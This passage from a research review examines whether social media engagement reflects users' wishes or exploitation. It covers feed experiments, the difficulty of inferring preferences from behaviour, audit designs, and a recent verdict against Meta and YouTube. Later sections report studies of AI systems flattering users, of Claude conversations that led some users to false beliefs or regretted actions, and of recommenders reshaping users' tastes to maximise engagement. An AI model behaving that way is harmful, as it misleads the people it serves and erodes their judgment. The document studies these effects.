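The researchers then tried to measure what people wanted as well as what they did. In a survey experiment with 4,120 participants, some saw more toxic posts than others, and those who did were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they weren't paid to. The researchers also asked how much money participants would need to read similar posts in a future task. People presumably ask for more money to read posts they like less.

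The answers depended on the kind of toxicity. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. For a post with swearing, they wanted about the same as for a milder version, and they found it more entertaining. So people may click on hateful posts they would rather not have seen, a small example of disowned engagement. Much of their engagement with rude posts, though, may be welcome. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, and it still includes the finding that toxic posts arouse curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

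### Do people want the posts that the algorithm picks?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

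People preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger, and readers said they felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm seems to have increased the time people spent without making them like their tweets much more, and it made them like the political tweets less.

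This is better evidence about endorsement than any measure of time, and it doesn't support the harshest view of engagement ranking. If the algorithm mostly served people things they disowned, they should have preferred the chronological tweets overall. But the question was about single tweets, not how long to spend reading them, and participants weren't scrolling freely late at night.

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because the new timeline left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly fell. A feed that follows what people say they want might therefore be more pleasant but one-sided. The timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so the exercise can't show what a platform could do with millions.

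A much larger later experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five new ranking algorithms on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. It used a browser extension to rearrange posts before people saw them, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) had done on X. Some of the algorithms promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and others added news or posts that defied political stereotypes.

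Averaged over the five algorithms, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that a platform's own feed isn't always the most engaging one available, and that changing it doesn't always reduce use.

The new feeds also made people's reported experiences on social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and had no effect on their well-being. The minutes spent on Facebook and Reddit, taken alone, could therefore be misread as evidence that the feeds were helping people escape the platforms. The decline in experience came mostly from the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and opposing views can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused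 no significant decline.

The experiment shows that a well-intentioned change can reduce time on a platform and leave people slightly less satisfied. It doesn't show that a feed designed around endorsement would fail, because the goal was to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and that hostility did fall a little. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

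### Has anyone isolated susceptibility?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of selecting videos for a particular user's susceptibility. Removing personalisation, as Kalra did, also removes the videos a user is glad to have found. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare two feeds that both suit her tastes, only one of which also selects for what keeps her watching against her own judgment. They would have to record how long she spends on each feed and ask her about that time.

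The closest test of this may be an experiment in which a recommender gained new information about late-night users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, for which 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For one week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 am and 5 am for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

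Use of the app between 1 am and 5 am went up by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content because it had rarely shown them any, so they had few chances to respond to it. The reminders to go to sleep gave them more chances, and their responses became training data that changed the recommender's estimate of their tastes. The resulting feed, which kept people up, showed the treated group more games, anime, sport and celebrity entertainment, and less about books, cars and current affairs.

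The effect is unusually large for such a small change to the feed, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Taken at face value, the results imply that a single clip of less than thirty seconds raised late-night use by 93% among the people who saw one because of the campaign. The groups were well matched beforehand, and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect, so the result is hard to dismiss, but it needs replicating.

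It is also unclear what the recommender learned. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between users and content. Some users may have been glad to find more videos about games. Others may have had a weakness for celebrity gossip late at night that the recommender had not previously detected. The researchers measured only use, which would rise in both cases.

Because recommenders keep learning, a short experiment may measure only the beginning of an effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects evidence from technology companies, describes a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect kept growing over more than four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

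Users adapt as well. People who turn off Netflix's autoplay may gradually lose the habit of long sessions, and the reduction of 21 minutes a day would then grow. Or they may get used to pressing play without thinking, and the reduction would shrink. An experiment lasting 10 to 17 days is too short to show which happens.

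## Can data tell the two explanations apart?

Platforms record every session, but without further assumptions, no amount of data about the 11 pm user's behaviour can settle whether she has a self-control problem or just likes videos, let alone whether the app is exploiting her.

### The same behaviour fits any preference

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. A reward function specifies how much she wants each action in each situation. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

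Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. So all of these explanations fit the user's seventy minutes:

| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To watch for seventy minutes | Perfectly rationally |
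| To stop after ten minutes | With too much weight on the present |
| Never to watch a video | By always doing what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She would watch whatever she wanted |

More data wouldn't help, since the proof allows the observer to know what she would do in every possible situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation seems to favour the silly ones over the sensible one in the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The first, third and fourth rows add very little to that program, and the third differs from the first only by a couple of minus signs. The second row has to specify how strong her bias is, when it applies and to which things, so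 its program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the silly explanations but don't prove it, and the result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who say they regret something usually do. Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and whoever interprets it has to assume that it is sincere.

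### Sensible explanations are hard to separate too

The problem remains even when all the candidate explanations are reasonable, so this theorem matters in practice even though nobody believes that the user always does what she wants least.

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who must complete a task by a deadline. The effort it takes varies from day to day, so she may delay because of present bias or because she is waiting for a convenient day. In their example, two people each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias (a β of 1). The other has a β of 0.8, knows it, and faces a somewhat different spread of costs. If they still haven't paid by the last day, each has just over a 73% chance of paying then. On each earlier day, their chances are also within 0.5% of each other.

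Heidhues and Strack prove that this is a general problem. If a person becomes steadily more likely to act as the deadline approaches, an observer can explain the pattern with any β by choosing a suitable distribution of costs. Researchers often get around this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution. In another example, the true β is 1, meaning the person has no self-control problem, and the analyst knows the average payoff and how much it varies, but not the shape of its distribution. If she assumes a normal distribution, she estimates a β of 0.82. If she assumes an extreme value distribution, another standard choice, she gets 0.56, which would indicate a severe self-control problem.

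In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) use numerical examples to show that adding deadlines doesn't help much in practice to distinguish the two. They also suspect that real data would rarely reveal whether people had forgotten the task. These results are about one-off tasks, so they don't apply directly to scrolling, but someone who keeps putting off bed might likewise be present-biased, waiting for a good place to stop, or unaware of the time.

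Other biases cause similar trouble. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who tries different options and misperceives some of the results. Suppose an app pleases her 40% of the time, but she mistakes half of her disappointments for pleasures, both with the app and with everything else she tries. She will then choose exactly like an unbiased user whom the app pleases 70% of the time and whose other options are better to match. When Biechy and colleagues trained software to tell such users apart by their actions, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves, similarly, that choices between pairs of options aren't enough to separate what people value from what they noticed and what the default was. This matters for video apps because autoplay is a default.

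Experiments can help if researchers first assume what kind of bias to look for. With confirmation bias, a user who expects to be pleased discounts her disappointments. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this by deliberately disappointing people, since a biased user keeps choosing an option after an unbiased one would have given up on it. In simulations, detection took 16 to 27 rounds, which they consider far too disruptive for real users. The test can fail completely for a bias that doesn't depend on what the user expects.

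### Inferring preferences by assuming a bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what a researcher can learn by making such an assumption. They assume hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. This leads to reversals much like those from present bias, which the person may or may not foresee. Their program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, impatience (k), false beliefs and random error, given what she did.

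In one example, a person walks to lunch three times. She goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip she takes a long detour that avoids passing the donuts. A program that assumes people are consistent infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as a random error. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who knows she would give in. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café.

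Neither figure supports a very confident conclusion, and both assume that the detour is a guide to what she really wants. Still, the example suggests looking at behaviour such as leaving a phone in the kitchen, or deleting an app on Sunday and reinstalling it on Wednesday, which provides evidence that a count of minutes leaves out.

Even when the assumed bias is the right one, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the preferences of someone who discounts non-exponentially to determine what would serve them best. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. The donut shop in Evans and colleagues' town stays in one place, but a recommender can put temptation wherever a user goes, and a model of the user's preferences won't show whether it is doing so.

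### When the shares add up to 150 percent

Suppose that researchers accept users' plans as the standard and ask about them before each session. They then randomly assign both the feed and a tool for limiting screen time. The results in this table are hypothetical, and show the minutes an average user watches beyond her plan:

| | Without limit tool | With limit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral feed | 20 | 0 |
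| Optimised feed | 50 | 5 |

If we treat the tool as removing the user's weakness, it saves 45 of the 50 minutes in the bottom left, or 90%. Removing the optimisation instead saves 30 minutes, or 60%. The two shares total 150%.

Weakness alone produces 20 minutes and optimisation alone produces 5. The other 25 minutes occur only when both are present, so removing either cause prevents them, and they count towards both shares.

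Epidemiologists have the same problem. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that a heart attack that doctors attribute to high blood pressure may be equally attributable to high cholesterol. Shares calculated for one cause at a time therefore usually total more than 100%, and which cause we credit is often arbitrary. We could make the shares total 100% by averaging each cause's share over every order in which the causes could be removed. This would give weakness 65% and optimisation 35%, but these numbers wouldn't predict the effect of any actual change to the app.

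So the question of which one caused it may have no single numerical answer, but we can ask how many minutes a specified change would save, and that does have one. Levine points out that persuading people to eat less and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity but have very different effects on deaths. Likewise, a lock on the app and a good night's sleep might both help with self-control but save different numbers of minutes. The 31% from *Digital Addiction* is the answer to one question of this kind. Neither that experiment nor the main feed experiments varied both limits and feeds, so none of them provides data for all four cells.

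### An effect is not yet manipulation

In the hypothetical experiment, the optimised feed clearly causes engagement that users disown. But it might do this just by offering better videos, which can be enough to make a present-biased user break her plan.

The interaction between the two causes doesn't show manipulation either. A lock protects people from any temptation, so a feed of excellent documentaries could produce the same four numbers as a feed that looks for moments of weakness.

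Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test. A system overrides a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. Applying the test requires knowing her preferences, which is the original problem. They acknowledge that the test also has no natural baseline, because a system that could have made her more rational but didn't would count as overriding her preferences too. The neutral feed would therefore count as overriding the preferences of any user who overran her plan by 20 minutes.

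An auditor therefore needs evidence about how the system gets the extra minutes.

### Five kinds of further evidence

If the system is finding a user's weak spots, her disowned minutes should grow faster than her endorsed ones as it learns about her. If she has an ordinary self-control problem, much of the gap between the two should be there from the first week. But the gap could also grow because of habit or changes in her life, since people change even without a recommender, as Carroll and colleagues note. To separate these explanations, the platform could reset what it has learned about a random group of long-standing users, which would leave their habits alone at first. If only their disowned minutes fell, that would suggest exploitation. If both kinds fell, the system had probably learned their tastes as well. Kalra ran a similar experiment in India but didn't ask users which minutes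 they endorsed. The full test needs both the platform's learned profiles and users' own reports of what they endorse.

Both explanations predict a bigger gap among users whose self-control is predictably worst, so researchers need to check whether the system treats these users differently. They could compare two users with the same interests, one of whom scores badly on a self-control questionnaire that the platform has no access to. If the low scorer's feed has more of the clips that people struggle to leave, especially at the hours when she finds it hardest to stop, the system is probably responding to her susceptibility. If the feeds are alike and she just stays longer, her own weakness is the better explanation. A difference between the feeds could still have a harmless cause, because tired people may like light videos and be glad to get them. Users can donate their viewing histories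 to researchers, but any susceptibility score that the platform calculates stays inside the company.

To test whether the influence depends on being hidden, researchers could tell a random group of users why each notification arrived when it did. If the gap shrinks, the influence probably depended partly on being hidden, which favours manipulation on the hidden-influence account. If the gap remains, ordinary weakness becomes more likely, but so does the open kind of manipulation that Noggle's account allows. The message might also shrink the gap just by reminding people of the time, so the comparison group needs an equally noticeable message that gives only the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand a system as a rough substitute for measuring covertness. Outsiders can run the disclosure test on volunteers' phones, but they need the company to tell them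 the true reasons for the timing.

Evidence that the system works against users' attempts to stop would be more damaging. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a system adapts so as to maintain or increase its influence on someone, its behaviour looks like the result of planning. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to set a limit, then check whether the app sends them more notifications or saves its most gripping clips for the minutes before the limit. If ordinary weakness were the whole explanation, the app would carry on as before or ease off, and any failure to stop would be the user's own. But a fixed rule that emails everyone who has been away for three days would also produce more messages, without responding to anyone's wish to stop. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca report in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that recommenders using reinforcement learning,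 some of which could plan over many steps, are still largely experimental. So if a platform does resist users' attempts to stop, it may well be because the company kept whichever rules did best in its tests. Researchers can record the notifications and clips on volunteers' phones, but the platform holds the rules that produced them.

The most direct test is to remove the inputs that could reveal susceptibility. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, ranking models may use the time of day and the user's location, device and recent activity. A platform could train a version of its model without the time and recent activity, and use it for a random group of users. If disowned minutes fall and endorsed minutes hold steady, the original model was probably using those inputs to detect when users were susceptible. If both fall, the inputs may have served a harmless purpose, such as offering news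 at breakfast and music at night. If neither changes, the result supports ordinary self-control failure, though other inputs may still indicate that it is late and the user is tired. Only the platform can run this test, and it has little reason to volunteer. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely permit such research because the results might damage their reputations.

### An audit, starting with the cheapest step

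1. **Settle the definitions.** Before collecting data, decide what counts as a user's plan, which account of manipulation to apply, and which changes to the app are worth considering. Otherwise it is easy to choose the definitions that suit the results.

2. **Read what the company already has.** This includes the ranking objective, the model's inputs, the notification rules and the results of past experiments. A regulator may be able to demand these. A memo saying that 11:40 works because people give in then would be better evidence of intent than any new experiment.

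3. **Measure the gap.** Ask a few hundred users how long they want to stay, during sessions as well as before and after, and collect their logs. Include people who have never complained. Comparing satisfaction across sessions of different lengths, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, costs little extra. If there is hardly any gap, stop here.

4. **Randomise what users can change themselves.** With their consent, vary autoplay, notifications, limits and, where the app offers one, a chronological feed. Crossing the feed with the limits gives a rough version of the four-cell table without the company's help. Add the disclosure test, and check whether the app responds to people's attempts to stop. If none of this suggests that the design matters, ordinary weakness is probably an adequate explanation, although users can't switch off everything that might be responsible.

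5. **Have the platform change the ranking.** Reset some users' profiles, remove the suspect inputs for others, and cross both changes with a limit tool. Record endorsed and disowned minutes separately.

6. **Keep the experiment running for months.** The first few weeks may mislead in either direction. This step is likely to cost the most, particularly for a company that has been earning money from minutes its users disown.

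## When does the gap itself mislead?

An audit depends on users' reports of which minutes they endorse, and these reports can mislead in either direction. The 11 pm user may disown an evening even though she had no trouble controlling herself and nobody manipulated her. She may also endorse an evening because the app has changed what she approves of.

### Regret that comes too easily

It is easy to say that you regret an evening of videos, and it may sound more respectable than saying you enjoyed it. In the Netflix experiment, most participants said they didn't like autoplay, but about half of those who went without it planned to turn it back on. Some participants may have given the answer they thought a sensible person would give. Asking people to pay is a partial check on whether they mean what they say. The *Digital Addiction* participants gave up money to keep their limit tool, which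 is hard to explain if all their dissatisfaction was pretended.

When the user is asked also matters. In the present-bias model, she would approve in advance of a video that gives her 15 units of pleasure tonight and 14 of tiredness tomorrow. But if she judges it at breakfast by how she feels then, she counts only the 14 units of tiredness and regrets watching it. This also gives too much weight to the present, but now it biases her against the video.

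She may also misremember how long she watched. If she thinks she watched for two hours but the log shows seventy minutes, she regrets fifty minutes of watching that didn't happen. Checking the log can at least correct that mistake.

### Calling a habit an addiction

People can be right that something is wrong with their use but mistakenly call it addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. According to Nature Asia's press release *Psychology* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Typical symptoms of addiction include cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage this mistake. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that used the phrase "social media addiction"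 and 50 that used "social media habit".

The 2% depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. Esther Rincón, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), points out that the two main diagnostic manuals don't include social media addiction, so researchers have to rely on questionnaires. *Social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis in which prevalence estimates ranged from 0 to 82% and averaged 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strict the criteria were. By the loosest criteria, 18% might not be an overestimate. Younger people, who tend to use Instagram more, might also give different answers.

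Small interview studies suggest that people use the word "addicted" both carefully and loosely. In *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction*, only young Spaniards whom the researchers had classed as medium or high risk called themselves addicted to their phones. But a student in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* said she was addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged.

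The gap may still be real, since someone with no cravings or withdrawal can spend an hour longer on Instagram than she wanted to. Most of the 18% may be right that they use the app too much, but mistaken in thinking they are addicted.

In their second study, Anderson and Wood divided 824 Instagram users into two groups and had one group reflect on their "addiction" before answering questions about their use. That group felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the app more. So if a survey of the gap opens with questions about addiction, it may cause some of the loss of control that people then report. People who feel less in control might also try less hard to stop, but the experiment measured feelings, not later use.

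### Wishing that nobody used it

A person can also have a considered objection to an app that is unrelated to her self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for a sum of money. A computer would set the actual payment, and the student's answers determined only whether she would get the offer, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

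The students answered for three situations. In the first, they would leave alone. In the second, the researchers would also be paying the other participants at their university to leave. In the third, they had to choose for everyone, themselves included, and could offer to pay as well as ask for payment. The average answers were:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
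| She leaves while others are paid to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the measure in the last row, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

Students stay on TikTok because leaving alone would make them even worse off. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using TikTok when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what she gets from staying off it. Both are measured against a world without TikTok, which counts as zero. The first answer gives u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55 and the third gives u(1, X) = −24, so u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79. On average, a student loses $24 from being on TikTok but would lose $79 if she alone left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

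A student in the trap judges that she should use TikTok given that everyone else does, and she acts on that judgment, so she isn't akratic. She needn't be present-biased, since she would make the same choice a month in advance. A lock on her own phone would make her worse off, moving her from −24 towards −79. Weak self-control could lower the value she puts on the app in all three situations, but it doesn't explain why she would want to be paid to quit by herself and yet would pay for everybody to quit.

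The trap also doesn't require anyone to manipulate her, because it can arise when all the students reason correctly about what the others are doing. Companies can make it worse, though. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a firm gains from making life unpleasant for people who don't use its product, and give the example of the green bubbles that mark texts from people without iPhones. That looks more like pressure than like exploiting a fault in someone's reasoning. But the students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, and if they overestimate what they would miss, that mistake helps keep them there.

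The percentages probably don't hold for students in general. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused seem to like the apps more. Even so, 39% of those who refused in the Instagram study said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. To test whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people valued positively even when the choice applied to everyone.

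On average, students wanted $39 to leave TikTok while others were leaving, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Together, these answers oddly imply that the average student would most like to be one of the few people still on it. Bursztyn and colleagues point to other research in which people value having what others don't. Some students may also have confused the three situations, despite a practice round and comprehension checks.

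The wording of a survey determines whether it records any of this as a gap. A student might say no if asked whether she wishes she used TikTok less, but yes if asked whether she wishes she and her friends all used it less.

### When the user's approval changes

The opposite error is to find no gap and conclude that the system has not influenced the user. Suppose the 11 pm user prefers lectures to celebrity gossip, but the app has far more gossip to show her. A recommender that maximises her viewing over a year could do well by getting her to love gossip. At the end of the year she would still watch for seventy minutes a night, but she would be glad to, so there would be no gap even though the recommender had changed her tastes.

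In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way for platforms to check for this before releasing a new recommender. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how users' preferences change in response to what they see. They then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the resulting changes in preferences with a baseline of "safe" changes.

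To measure the difference, they take the items a user would choose under the new recommender and value them twice, once by the preferences she would develop with it and once by the baseline preferences. If a gossip clip is worth 9 by the first set of preferences and 3 by the second, it adds 6 to the total. A high total means the recommender is satisfying tastes it produced.

The main baseline is how her preferences would have changed without the recommender. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random. In their simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. It scored 35% worse than a system that considered only the next choice, and that system scored 40% worse than one they penalised for departing from the baseline. The simulated users followed an assumed model of how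 tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence happens in practice.

### Every baseline is open to dispute

The simplest baseline is what the user wanted when she started, but Carroll and colleagues point out in their later paper on manipulation that many changes are for the better, as when a news app leaves someone better informed. There may also be no earlier preference to return to. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. Judged by the lawyer's initial preferences, the colleague would count as a bad influence. Brown thinks recommendations can also help people by prompting them to question who they are.

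A random feed avoids freezing the user's tastes, but it has effects of its own. It might bore her, or never show her the lecture series that would have become her favourite. A recommender that introduced her to the series would then get a high score, which counts against it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its method will penalise some harmless systems, and treats a high score as a reason to investigate further. The method can also miss harm, because a person's tastes may drift naturally towards something she would hate. If she was already developing a gambling habit, a system that did nothing to change that would look safe.

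Taking away recommenders altogether wouldn't provide a neutral baseline either, because friends, television and advertising would still affect what she likes. Choosing a baseline means deciding which of these influences count as normal, and that can't be decided from viewing data, however much there is.

The problem remains even if we know exactly how a person's preferences would change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents preferences as a reward function, which scores each action an AI system might take, and lets those actions change the function. In one example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob now scores being shown them at −100, but would score it at +100 once they had converted him.

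A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two rounds. Over three rounds, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the score for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at that moment.

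Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Scoring by final preferences can instead reward harmful changes. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, but it satisfies her more by soothing her worries about her health. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how she got there, though she would have been horrified at the start.

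The paper compares eight possible objectives. Each either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so restrictive that the system must do nothing in many situations. We can't identify the right objective from the scores alone, because our judgment also depends on what the scores describe. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system gives Bob language lessons, which he hates until he can speak the language. The scores could be the same, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

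### Chatbots that users rate highly

Studies of AI assistants provide some of the best current evidence of influence that users approve of. Researchers have concentrated on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

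People who talked to the flattering chatbot came away about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. About as many people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair as described the critical one that way.

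Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them, but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If he is right, a survey of satisfied users would miss this effect.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of flattery compared with ordinary good advice, because the other chatbot had instructions to find fault. A balanced adviser might have scored better than either. The conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The researchers collected the ratings before telling participants, at the end, which kind of chatbot they had used. A second rating afterwards would have shown whether people still approved of the chatbot once they knew.

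The flattery itself was realistic for its time. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other users, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The companies have since released newer models.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and two other institutions looked for similar patterns in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

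The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern changed when there were signs that the potential had become real. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have adopted someone else's value judgments or acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

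Ratings stayed above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of these beliefs, and most expressed no regret. The conversations seem to have affected these users most, but their ratings don't show it.

The contrast between high ratings and later regret comes partly from the method. The classifiers often identified a distorted action from the user's expression of regret, so it is unsurprising that those users gave low ratings. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so they missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. People who leave ratings may also be unusual. And the higher ratings don't prove that users liked the distortion, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

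It is also doubtful whether Claude manipulated these users. Anthropic says they weren't passive, because they asked what to do or who was right and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, although the summaries of the conversations support it. On Klenk's account, the influence could still be manipulative if Claude gave whatever answer pleased people, without regard to whether it showed them good reasons.

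Cheng and colleagues worry that training on users' approval will make assistants more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested whether optimising for approval also makes answers more disempowering. They used a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so on this test optimising for approval neither made the problem much worse nor removed it.

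### Using the gap in an audit

A reported gap shows that a person's behavior conflicts with some judgment she has made. An auditor should make a few quick checks before looking for a cause in her self-control or in the app. She should give similar answers at breakfast and in the afternoon, and when the question isn't preceded by a preamble about addiction. Her estimate of the time she spends on the app should roughly match the log. She should also want to use the app less even if her friends stay on it, because otherwise a limit on her phone may leave her worse off.

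If there is hardly any gap, an auditor can stop looking for disowned engagement but not for manipulation, because the user may simply like the app or the app may have changed her standards. To tell which, the auditor needs to know what she wanted before she started using it and whether she still approves of her use once she learns how it chooses what to show her. Platforms could ask new users what they want when they sign up, but it is too late to ask people who have been on the app for ten years what they wanted before they joined.

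Even good answers may not settle the question. Suppose the user said when she joined that she would hate to become someone who watches gossip every night. Now she knows how the feed works and loves watching it. Both answers are sincere, and she watches for seventy minutes whichever answer we compare that with.

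## How have courts and regulators divided responsibility between user and design?

Courts must decide liability without waiting for an experiment that varies both the feed and the user's self-control. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury reached the first American verdict in a social media addiction case. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M.

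### The case against Instagram and YouTube

K.G.M. sued in July 2023. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), she claimed the platforms' design had made her use them compulsively from the age of six. She blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said this use had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

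Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore focused their arguments on how the apps were designed to deliver posts and videos rather than on what was in them.

This distinction works well for autoplay, which does the same thing whatever the next video is. It is harder to apply to a recommender, which chooses the content. If a ranking model keeps a user engaged by finding clips she can't stop watching, her engagement depends on both the model and the clips.

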